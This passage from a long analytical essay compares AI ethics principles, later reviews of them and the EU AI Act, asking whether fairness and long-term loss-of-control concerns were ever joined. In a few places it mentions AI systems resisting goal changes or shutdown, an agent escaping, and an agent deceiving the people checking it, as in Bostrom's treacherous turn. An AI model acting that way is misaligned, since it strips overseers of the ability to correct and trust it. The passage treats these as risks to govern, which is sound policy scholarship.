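| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which excludes military uses |
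| Longer-term concerns | Duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models |

Some of Metzinger's red lines therefore became law after all. Malta's data protection authority notes that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (IDPC, 2025).

The Act deals with discrimination mainly through its rules for "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use, such as in hiring, lending or policing. A score like COMPAS would probably qualify. Providers of these systems must examine their data for bias, keep automatic logs and make sure people can oversee and stop the system. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

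The Act addresses loss of control through a different set of duties, which depend on what a model can do. These duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

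A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups that wrote it. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-improvement and resistance to goal changes among the possible causes of loss of control. It mentions discrimination only as an example of other risks that developers should consider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

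If a software firm builds a hiring agent on one of these models, the firm must check the agent for bias, and the model's developer must assess whether people could lose control of the model. The strongest link between these duties is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers both deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Both companies would use this definition, so a discriminatory decision and an agent's escape could each require a report. But a developer that uses a model only for internal work may have neither set of duties. The Montreal Declaration's article on testing left the same gap.

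The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market had two more years to comply. The Commission's power to fine the developers of these models began on 2 August 2026. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. On either timetable, the Act required developers to assess loss of control at least a year before it required makers of hiring filters to check for bias.

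## Shared wording, shared people and what later reviews counted

When the European experts started work in 2018, they had dozens of earlier principles to draw on, some of which already borrowed from others.

### Three borrowed sentences

The clearest borrowings are in the Asilomar Principles, whose organisers had begun by collecting existing reports.

| Earlier text | Asilomar Principles | What changed |
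|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, tenet 1: members promise to try to make "AI technologies benefit and empower as many people as possible" | Principle 14: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible" | A promise by members became a rule for everybody |
| Partnership on AI, tenet 8: "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness among AI scientists and engineers" | Principle 4: "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers | "Openness" became "transparency" |
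| Bostrom's common good principle, as IEEE quoted it: developers should build very capable AI only "for the benefit of all humanity" and to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" | Principle 23: the same two conditions for superintelligence, in the opposite order | The Future of Life Institute added "rather than one state or organization" |

The tenets came out more than three months before the Asilomar conference. The Future of Life Institute did not name the reports it had collected, so both groups could have used a common source. But two close matches make direct borrowing much more likely.

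It is harder to tell how Bostrom's principle reached the Asilomar list. IEEE had quoted it three weeks earlier, in a draft chapter by a committee that Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute co-chaired. But Bostrom was at Asilomar, and his book had been out since 2014, so participants could have found the sentence without IEEE's draft.

None of these sentences connects deployed algorithms with future agents. Two express general good intentions and the other is only about superintelligence.

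IEEE's draft also explicitly mentions another of the six projects, the Partnership on AI. IEEE's General AI committee wanted review boards for very capable systems to follow common standards, and suggested that the Partnership might help develop them. The detailed requirements that the Partnership published in 2019 were for a different kind of system, the risk scores used by courts.

Borrowed wording is evidence that one group read another's text, but not that anyone behaved differently because of it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers judged eleven ethical scenarios from their field. There was no statistically significant difference between the answers of those who had seen the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and those who had not. The result is discouraging for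 anyone who expects engineers to follow the principles they read, but it has less bearing on principles that work through standards and laws, as the European guidelines eventually did.

### People who worked on several documents

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Francesca Rossi | Represented IBM in the Partnership; co-chaired IEEE's committee on embedding values; signed the Asilomar Principles |
| Terah Lyons | Executive secretary of the White House subcommittee; later the Partnership's first executive director |
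| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the Asilomar Principles; helped to write the draft Montreal Declaration |
| Richard Mallah | Co-chaired IEEE's General AI committee; attended Asilomar |
| Jaan Tallinn | Sat on IEEE's committee on embedding values; attended and sponsored Asilomar |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Sat on IEEE's General AI committee; signed the Asilomar Principles |
| Dario Amodei | Spoke at the White House's safety workshop; attended Asilomar |

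The largest overlap is between IEEE and Asilomar, which share four people. Three of them, Mallah, Tallinn and Yampolskiy, were closely involved with the long-term concerns. Nobody in the table was known mainly for work on biased algorithms. Kate Crawford, who was known mainly for that work, spoke at Asilomar but published her own recommendations through the AI Now Institute.

These people could have carried ideas from one project to another, but those who had a role in a project did not necessarily influence its text. Lyons joined the Partnership after its founders had written the tenets. Bengio and Yampolskiy signed a list that about 150 other people had helped to shape.

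In at least three cases, someone knew of a connection between the two concerns, but the next document left it out. Rossi's wider version of Asilomar's value alignment principle would have covered risk scores, but the wording did not change. Lyons came from a subcommittee that had treated fairness and safety as related technical problems, but the Partnership then gave them separate working groups. Bengio argued at the time of Asilomar that a more equal society would make AI safer, but the final Montreal Declaration covers equality at length without mentioning General AI. One well-placed person was evidently not enough to get a connection into a text that many people had to approve.

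### Five reviews

Academics soon began to compare these documents systematically. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) used software to search for keywords. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) was an attempt to write a short list that would cover all the longer ones. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed as many guidelines as they could find for *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), the published version of an earlier paper by Hagendorff, examined omissions as well as overlaps. Jessica Fjeld and her colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Principled Artificial Intelligence* in 2020.

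| Review | Sample | Method | Long-term concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 sets of principles | Keyword search on ten topics | Counted, as a topic of their own |
| Floridi and Cowls | 47 principles from six documents | Sorting into five broad principles | Merged, mostly into avoiding harm |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 documents | Labelling of passages, then grouping of labels into 11 principles | No label for General AI; related labels merged |
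| Hagendorff | 22 guidelines | A table of 22 issues, marked where a guideline discusses them | Left out |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 documents | Sorting into eight themes | No theme; "long term effects" came under professional responsibility |

Later reviews found fairness in most or all of the documents they examined. Jobin and colleagues found justice or fairness in 68 of 84, Hagendorff found it in 18 of 22, and Fjeld and colleagues found it in all 36. The reviews counted a little loosely. Hagendorff's 2019 table credits both the Partnership's tenets and the Asilomar Principles with discussing "fairness, non-discrimination, justice", although neither text mentions bias or discrimination. He may have been thinking of passages on shared benefits. Floridi and Cowls explicitly cited shared benefit and shared prosperity as Asilomar's contribution to justice. A document could therefore be counted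 as covering fairness without containing anything that would have helped a defendant like Paul Zilly.

### What happened to "capability caution"

Floridi and Cowls took four of their five principles from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They added explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

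Their sample includes only three of the Partnership's eight tenets and omits Asilomar's five principles on research. It takes only the general principles from version 2 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, so the count excludes the chapter on General AI. It does include all five of Asilomar's longer-term principles, which make up about a tenth of the 47 principles counted.

One of those five, principle 19 ("Capability Caution"), changed several times before entering the framework. The changes began in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, where Cowls and Floridi had earlier counted 44 principles from five documents.

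| Stage | Wording | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles | People should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" | Nobody should take it for granted that AI will stop at some level |
| Cowls and Floridi's earlier count | A need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities" | Something about very capable AI calls for care |
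| Text of the 2019 review | "Capability Caution" in a heading, after privacy and security | The phrase has something to do with avoiding harm |
| Table in the 2019 review | A dot for Asilomar under non-maleficence | Asilomar is against harm, like the other documents with a dot |

Principle 19 is a rule about what to believe. Under it, people who don't know how far AI will go should admit it, and a planner can break the rule without harming anyone. The White House's forecast that human-level machines were "very unlikely" within 20 years is arguably a strong assumption about AI's limits, but it would be odd to call the forecast a failure to avoid harm. In the earlier count, the principle had already become a caution about AI's capabilities rather than about assumptions. The 2019 table gave no indication that anyone had written a principle about the limits of AI.

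Floridi and Cowls put Asilomar principle 23, on superintelligence, in a different category, beneficence. The principle is titled "Common Good", and they grouped it with a British parliamentary committee's wish that AI serve "the common good and the benefit of humanity". The committee's principle covers all AI, while Asilomar's sets a condition on building superintelligence, which did not exist. Floridi and Cowls named recursive self-improvement as a danger, in the same sentence as an arms race, but did not discuss principles 20 and 21, on planning for advanced AI and for catastrophic risks.

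Merging also led Floridi and Cowls to a useful conclusion under autonomy, that people should decide which decisions to hand over and that any delegation "should also remain overridable in principle". This covers both a court that wants to stop using a risk score and a company that wants to stop an agent, and it fills the gap in Asilomar's principle on human control. Their example, however, is a pilot who switches off the autopilot, which does not resist. They did not address the harder problem of corrigibility, which IEEE's General AI committee had raised.

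The framework's omissions mattered because others used it. Floridi and Cowls reported that the European expert group had largely adopted it, and that the group's guidelines had influenced the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which reached 42 countries. The review discloses that Floridi was a member of the expert group, and he was among those who opposed its passage on General AI. It would be unfair to conclude that he and Cowls meant to suppress the subject, because they kept Asilomar's longer-term principles when they could easily have excluded them along with the research ones.

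Jobin and colleagues did much the same thing to a larger sample. Their category of non-maleficence, which they found in 60 of 84 documents, includes the labels "safety", "precaution" and "non-subversion", the last of which is the title of Asilomar's principle 17. "Common good" is again under beneficence. Where the documents specified a harm, it was usually discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury, and the figure of 60 does not reveal how many of them were also worried about losing control of an agent. (The two reviews were not wholly independent. Effy Vayena, one of Jobin's co-authors, had worked with Floridi on a set of policy recommendations that used the five principles.)

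### How many guidelines discussed General AI?

Reviewers who asked this directly gave three different answers.

In 2019, Hagendorff wrote that no guideline in his sample discussed existential threats or the danger of a malevolent General AI. In the published version of his paper, he repeated that the guidelines did not discuss General AI and counted this among omissions "that can be justified" because the technology was purely speculative. He acknowledged that guidelines could discuss whether to prohibit some lines of research, since much of the AI community took the danger seriously.

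Hagendorff was wrong about his own sample. It includes the Asilomar Principles, one of which mentions "catastrophic or existential risks", and IEEE's 2016 draft, which has a seven-page chapter on General AI and superintelligence. It also includes the White House report and OpenAI's charter, which is entirely about General AI. Hagendorff marked an issue as present if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph, or more briefly if the guideline was very short. IEEE's chapter easily meets that standard, but none of the 22 rows in his table was for General AI, so he could not mark it there.

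The mistake also undermines his explanation that most of the guidelines came from people with a computer science background, and that real experts tend to find the idea of strong AI absurd. IEEE is an association of engineers, and many of those who approved the Asilomar Principles were AI researchers.

Zeng and colleagues found that most of the 27 proposals they reviewed did not cover General AI or superintelligence, and recommended that future proposals do so. This is probably the most reliable of the three answers, because they made the subject one of their ten topics and searched for it. The result still depends on which texts they searched, and like Floridi and Cowls, they used only the general principles from IEEE's version 2.

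*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) reports nearly the opposite, that most AI principles "cover broad aspects of AGI" while the materials for putting them into practice do not discuss it. "Broad aspects" is a loose standard, and a duty to keep AI under human control might meet it even if it was written only for hospital software. The finding about practice fits IEEE's experience better, since bias and fail-safe design were easier to standardise than corrigibility.

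Fjeld and colleagues came closest to counting worries about General AI with an item on considering long-term effects, which they found in about a third of their documents. But that item covers the long-term effects of any AI, including a hiring filter that changes who enters a profession over 20 years, so it doesn't show how many documents raised worries about General AI.

### Why counting topics cannot show integration

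Zeng and colleagues were the most explicit about their method, which makes its limits easy to see. They chose keywords for each topic by hand, then used word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, to find others with similar meanings. They measured the similarity of two words with vectors $\vec{u}$ and $\vec{v}$ as

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\vec{u}\cdot\vec{v}}{|\vec{u}|\,|\vec{v}|}$$

They ranked candidate words by this measure and cut off each list at the first word whose meaning was obviously different. This added "fair" and "unfair" to the list for "fairness". They counted a proposal as covering a topic if any word on that topic's list appeared anywhere in the proposal.

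Suppose two documents each contain the words "discrimination" and "superintelligence" once. One requires the same outside auditor to check hiring filters for unequal error rates and advanced agents for signs that they are evading control. The other condemns discrimination in its preamble and, on its last page, calls for research on superintelligence. A review that checks only whether the words appear would give both the same marks, and would do the same for a document that mentioned superintelligence only to dismiss it as science fiction.

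Integration is a relation between topics, and there are many more possible relations than topics. With ten topics there are

$$\frac{10\times 9}{2}=45$$

pairs that a document might or might not connect. The ten yes-or-no answers in a topic count leave all 45 open.

Two common topics will appear together in many documents whether or not anyone connects them, so counting those documents does not show a connection. Jobin and colleagues found fairness in 68 of 84 documents and non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, in 60. At least 44 documents (68 + 60 − 84) must therefore contain both. That is more than half the sample, and the overlap would exist even if every document treated the two topics separately.

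Single words can mislead too. Zeng and colleagues noticed that "race" means competition in the Asilomar Principles but a ground for discrimination in a trade union federation's list. Asilomar's signatories treat "self-improvement" as a danger in machines, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence treats it as a duty of its members. "Transparency" can serve fairness, by letting people check a decision, or safety, by making a system easier to trace and control. Zeng and colleagues praised the Asilomar Principles for separating judicial transparency from failure transparency. They also suggested that the word's ambiguity reflects an "inner linkage" between topics, which is the closest any of the five reviews came to looking for integration. The Asilomar list also uses the word in a third sense, in principle 4, which asks for transparency among researchers.

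*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines. A sample that large gives a better picture of how common each topic is, but someone still has to read the passages to find out whether a reason given for one topic supports another. Clarke, who merged 30 sets of principles into a list of 50, advised readers to consider why authors framed statements as they did, what the qualifying words do and what is missing. His advice suits a comparison of six documents much better than a comparison of 200.

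Jobin and colleagues read 84 documents closely and still found it unclear which principles should come first and how to resolve conflicts between them. This finding bears on the fourth test, a rule for competing claims. In their example, developers need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but privacy requires giving people more control over their data. If the guidelines had not settled a conflict between two concerns about deployed algorithms, it is not surprising that they had no rule for dividing money between deployed algorithms and future agents.

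Reviewers have also produced their own lists of recommendations. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which compares the approaches of the European Union, the United States, China and IEEE, recommends researching existential risks and making rules that explicitly address General AI. Its next recommendation is to prevent algorithmic bias and share AI's benefits fairly. Both recommendations are sensible, but the paper does not connect them.

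### Assumptions that the documents share

Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark's *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019) examined how a small number of prominent statements framed the debate, and which questions that framing shut out, instead of counting topics. In their reading, the statements presented AI as inevitable, experts as the people who should oversee it, and ethics as mainly a matter of better design. The statements hardly mentioned the possibility of not building a system. Greene and colleagues thought the statements had adopted some of the critics' language but not their more radical demands. Jobin and colleagues mention a related suspicion that companies use ethical principles to turn social problems into technical ones or to avoid regulation.

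Much of this applies to the six documents. The Montreal Declaration left out the moratorium that some workshop participants had wanted. Asilomar's principle 23 sets conditions for developing superintelligence but doesn't address whether anyone should develop it. The White House subcommittee discussed how agencies could show that a risk score was fair, which is a narrower question than whether a court should use one.

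The fit is imperfect, since the Partnership's members promised to oppose AI that violates human rights, Asilomar's signatories wanted to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the final European guidelines sometimes require developers to stop. Montreal's organisers also gave the public a much larger role than a purely expert-driven process would have.

A topic count would miss these assumptions because the documents rarely stated them. The assumptions also apply to both deployed algorithms and future agents. Someone who wants courts to abandon risk scores and someone who wants companies not to build superintelligence are making the same kind of request, and most of the documents made little allowance for either.

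## Was joining the two concerns useful?

While the six documents were appearing, people who worked on AI disagreed about whether the two concerns should be discussed together. Some thought talk of superintelligence took attention away from people whom algorithms were already harming. Others thought the two camps had problems in common, or that "near-term" and "long-term" were confusing labels.

### A blind spot

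Crawford and Calo had helped to organise the White House workshops. In the week of the White House report, *Nature* published their article *There is a blind spot in AI research*. Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers, funders and the public can give only limited attention to the effects of AI.
2. Fears about superintelligence take up a good deal of it.
3. Deployed algorithms already do harm, often to disadvantaged groups, and there are no agreed methods for assessing their lasting effects.
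4. Work on the feared future does little to reduce that harm.

It follows that fears about the future leave present harms worse than they need to be.

Most of the article's evidence is about the harms. One example is a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. Its recommendations included sending patients with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study the hospital rules and insurance policies behind such records, and to consider whether anyone should build a given system at all.

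They offered much less evidence of distraction. They wrote that thought experiments had dominated public debate, but they did not show that anyone had neglected biased algorithms because of superintelligence. (Weld made a similar complaint at the time of Asilomar, also without figures.)

The best reply is that total attention can grow. Suppose journalists spend 100 hours a week on the harms of AI, all of it on deployed algorithms. Fears of superintelligence then lead them to spend 150 hours, 30 percent of it on superintelligence. Deployed algorithms now get 105 hours, which is a smaller share but more attention than before. To show distraction, a critic needs evidence that attention to deployed algorithms fell, or that it would have risen further without the fears of superintelligence.

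The complaint grew louder in 2023. By then, according to *Big bang, low bar*, the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing existential risk, and *Nature*'s editors wanted people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a milder position. It accepts that long-term risks are serious, but objects to the "outsized attention" that General AI receives while highly capable models already need governing. This objection is harder to refute because it is only about how attention is divided.

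### Presentists and futurists

Six days before the White House report, Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had to choose between the two concerns, since some actions would address both. Baum (2018) developed the idea in an academic paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, which called the two camps presentists and futurists. He reasoned that some measures reduce both present and future harm, that people can adopt them without agreeing on which harm matters more, and that quarrelling uses up energy that could go into those measures. He therefore wanted the camps to unite against researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and leave its effects to others.

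He proposed three kinds of joint work:

- **Norms.** Persuade AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, mainly through near-term examples, which are easier to sell. If the norm lasts, it will still apply when more advanced systems arrive.
- **Technical research.** Work on problems that occur at any level of capability, such as the five in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **Policy.** Bring people who understand AI into government, where they can deal with present systems and prepare for later ones.

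Baum also observed that futurists usually start from a concern for future generations and come to AI because it might affect them. For such people, AI competes for attention with nuclear war and climate change. This weakens the distraction argument, because a donor who gave up on superintelligence might turn to one of those causes rather than to auditing risk scores. The point does not apply inside a government AI office, where both concerns draw on one budget.

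The proposal is weakest on fairness. Discrimination is not among the five technical problems, and one of the policies Baum mentions, a rule to choose the AI design "more beneficial to society", is as vague as anything in the six documents. Presentists might also suspect that futurists were using them, because Baum hoped that some people who joined over present harms would come to care about the long term. He acknowledged that the belief that all people count equally leads many to oppose racial bias, but that someone who extends it to billions of future people may decide that racial bias today matters little in comparison.

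*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) gave each camp a reason to cooperate. It argued that people with long-term concerns should follow present work because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on present harms could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. The exchange is a little uneven, because a forecast helps a regulator prepare for the next generation of hiring software but would not have helped Paul Zilly, whose problem was a score already in use.

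*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) strengthens the case for cooperation by arguing that present harms can worsen other threats to human survival. For example, software that spreads falsehoods could make a country less able to respond to a pandemic. On this view, some work on present harms is already long-term work. But a futurist who accepted the argument would still choose which present harms to work on by how they connect to catastrophe, and a biased parole score has no obvious connection to it.

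Critics of the long-term concerns have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same overlap. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggests that focusing on present problems would also counter longer-term risks, which would make separate work on superintelligence less necessary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related argument, that governments can prevent AI catastrophes by curbing ordinary human recklessness and malice. It replies that people may have to study such catastrophes to learn which human failings matter most.

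### Four scales

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They argued that each label combines several differences, and that because people can agree about one and disagree about another, the labels hide both shared interests and neglected subjects. They distinguished four scales.

| Scale | Runs from | To | Example and its place |
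|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's systems | Much more advanced ones | A current hiring filter is at the near end |
| Impacts | Immediate effects | Effects far in the future | Data-hungry apps that slowly change what people expect of privacy are towards the far end |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative ones | COMPAS's unequal error rates are near the well-understood end |
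| Extremity | Effects of any size | Only very large effects | Human extinction is at the large end |

The separation helps with problems like the privacy example, which belongs to neither camp because the apps already exist but their effects may last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone did most of their research in this area because few others were working on it. They also noticed that the White House report treats "long-term concerns" and General AI as the same thing, which leaves out the distant effects of present systems.

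Prunkl and Whittlestone traced one public dispute to this confusion. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which few experts expected superintelligence soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not require superintelligence to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

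Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that the most extreme problems tend to be the least certain, and suggested that this tension might be what divides the camps. Even with better labels, a funder who has rated two proposals on all four scales still faces the hardest choice, which is how much certainty to give up to address a more extreme problem.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

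In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people can act together despite such disagreements. He observed that participants in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, while disagreeing about fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges might both rule that a city cannot ban a certain march, although one values free speech because it helps people find the truth and the other because it respects the speaker.

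In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguished agreements of this kind from agreements on abstract formulas, such as "equality under the law". People who support the same formula may disagree about particular cases. They need such formulas to write a constitution, but they also need to agree on particular cases to live under it.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy. They argued that the camps would not soon settle their disagreement about future AI, that some policies could not wait, and that governments would listen less to experts who seemed to be rival interest groups. They therefore urged both camps to back certain policies that each could support for its own reasons. They cited as a precedent a group of scientists who opposed anti-missile defences during the Cold War. By keeping to a common position on concrete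 goals, the group helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

Asilomar's principle 18, which opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, is a good case for joining the two concerns. A human rights lawyer may object that such weapons will misidentify people, and some ethnic groups more often than others. An AI researcher may fear that rival armies will give up human control over increasingly capable machines. Both can support a rule that no weapon may fire at a person unless a human has approved that target, even if neither accepts the other's reason.

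The principle as written does not contain this rule. Its signatories agreed only on a wording, and two of them could still disagree about every actual weapon. Stix and Maas warned against stopping at an agreement on vague principles, because it would make the underlying disagreement harder to discuss and would not produce a policy.

Even agreement on the precise rule could break down. Suppose engineers build a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers and makes them equally often for every group. The lawyer's objection no longer applies, but the researcher's is as strong as before. Because the two never discussed their reasons, they have no agreed way to decide whether to keep the rule. Stix and Maas accepted that such agreements can be brittle and regarded them as a stopgap.

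### A fairer system that nobody understands

In 2019, a year before her paper with Prunkl, Jess Whittlestone made a different criticism with Rune Nyrup and other colleagues. They argued that principles broad enough for everyone to accept give little guidance, because the difficult cases are those where two principles conflict. They concluded that people who write principles should identify these conflicts and work out how to resolve them.

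None of the six documents did this for fairness and long-term concerns, so this section uses an invented case. A benefits agency receives 20,000 valid claims a year, 4,000 of them from an ethnic minority. Its staff decide claims using a simple formula that they fully understand. An AI agent could replace the formula, but it would work with little supervision, and nobody can explain how it reaches its decisions.

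| | Formula | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minority claims wrongly refused | 240 (6%) | 80 (2%) |
| Other claims wrongly refused | 320 (2%) | 320 (2%) |
| Can staff explain a decision? | Yes | No |

Fairness favours the agent and human control favours the formula. A list that contains both principles leaves the agency where it started.

It helps to ask how bad a loss of control would be. In a normal year the agent prevents 160 wrongful refusals. If it went wrong without anyone noticing, it might refuse all 20,000 claims. By that measure the agent is worth using only if the yearly chance of such a failure is below

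$$\frac{160}{20{,}000}=0.8\%$$

Nobody could confidently put the chance that low for a system they don't understand. But if staff check a sample after every 1,000 claims and can switch back to the formula, a failure affects at most 1,000 people, and the agency can tolerate a chance of failure of up to about 16 percent. This suggests the rule that an agency should adopt the fairer system if people can check it often enough to limit the damage. The rule doesn't work for an agent that can deceive the people checking it, such as the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

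A defender of general principles can reply that nobody could write such a rule in advance for every conflict. Principles may also be useful earlier, by bringing together people who would otherwise not have met. That defence applies better to Asilomar, which both Crawford and Bostrom attended, than to a guideline for engineers.

### Headlines about extinction

Researchers can test the distraction argument's prediction, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw five news items about threats to human existence, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the manner of the *New York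 Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how great their impact would be. As expected, the items about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two studies. If the distraction argument is right, these items should also lower the ratings of immediate harms.

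| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of reading about extinction | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

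The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

Only one of the seven results suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found no such drop, though all its participants were American, while half of those in the second were British. People in every group, including the control group, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

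The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent distraction. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a high rating, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

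### Laws, searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence in public life that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. They broke the argument into four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, more power over policy for technology executives, more corporate talk about the future, and laws aimed at future AI. For each, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms. They found the claims largely unsupported. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

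Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in this conclusion. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Swoboda and colleagues cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and job losses, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation does not support the distraction argument, since the order also covered the most powerful models.

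They relied partly on an analysis of internet searches and grants from 2023, when existential risk was often in the news. It estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most other subjects, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

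The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The yearly amount rose from $114,000 to about $443,000 just after a spring of many warnings about extinction from AI. A critic would have predicted a fall, though one foundation's decision proves little about funding in general.

Swoboda and colleagues conceded that the two concerns can compete for staff. A developer worried about present harms might first remove biased and abusive text from a model's training data. Someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective and want the same people to work on something else.

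### Who writes papers with whom

If the documents of 2016–2018 had brought the two camps together, researchers might later have worked together more. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used 216 keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from a total of 102,329. They labelled 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and only 609 as mixed.

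Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. The remaining links depended on very few people and papers. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps, and removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within a camp to 90.7 percent.

These figures probably make the separation look cleaner than it is. Among authors with at least two papers, the only ones in the network, 51 percent had mixed records. Yet the published percentages leave no room for a mixed group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers', were within their own camp. For every collaboration across the divide, that means about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and

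$$\frac{2.77+2.14}{2.77+2.14+1}\approx 83.1\%$$

The calculation must therefore either omit the mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. Part of the result also comes from the labelling method, because two people who write a paper together share its keywords and so are more likely to receive the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared the network with randomly shuffled labels, but this does not remove the effect.

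The study still gives good evidence that papers combining the two vocabularies are rare. It cannot show whether the principles documents helped, because it has no data from before 2020.

The division between safety and ethics also differs from the division between future and present. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, found a great deal of AI safety research on immediate, practical problems with current systems. One example is research on adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working when somebody deliberately feeds it misleading input. Roytburg and Miller would probably count a paper on protecting today's image recognition from such input as safety research, even if its authors had never thought about superintelligence.

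Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warned that equating safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who study safety for other reasons, give the public a false idea of the field, and lead people who doubt the existential risk to resist safety measures in general. They proposed a broader definition of safety. This would make the camps look closer, but would not by itself lead a robustness researcher to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

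### Two institutions that covered both

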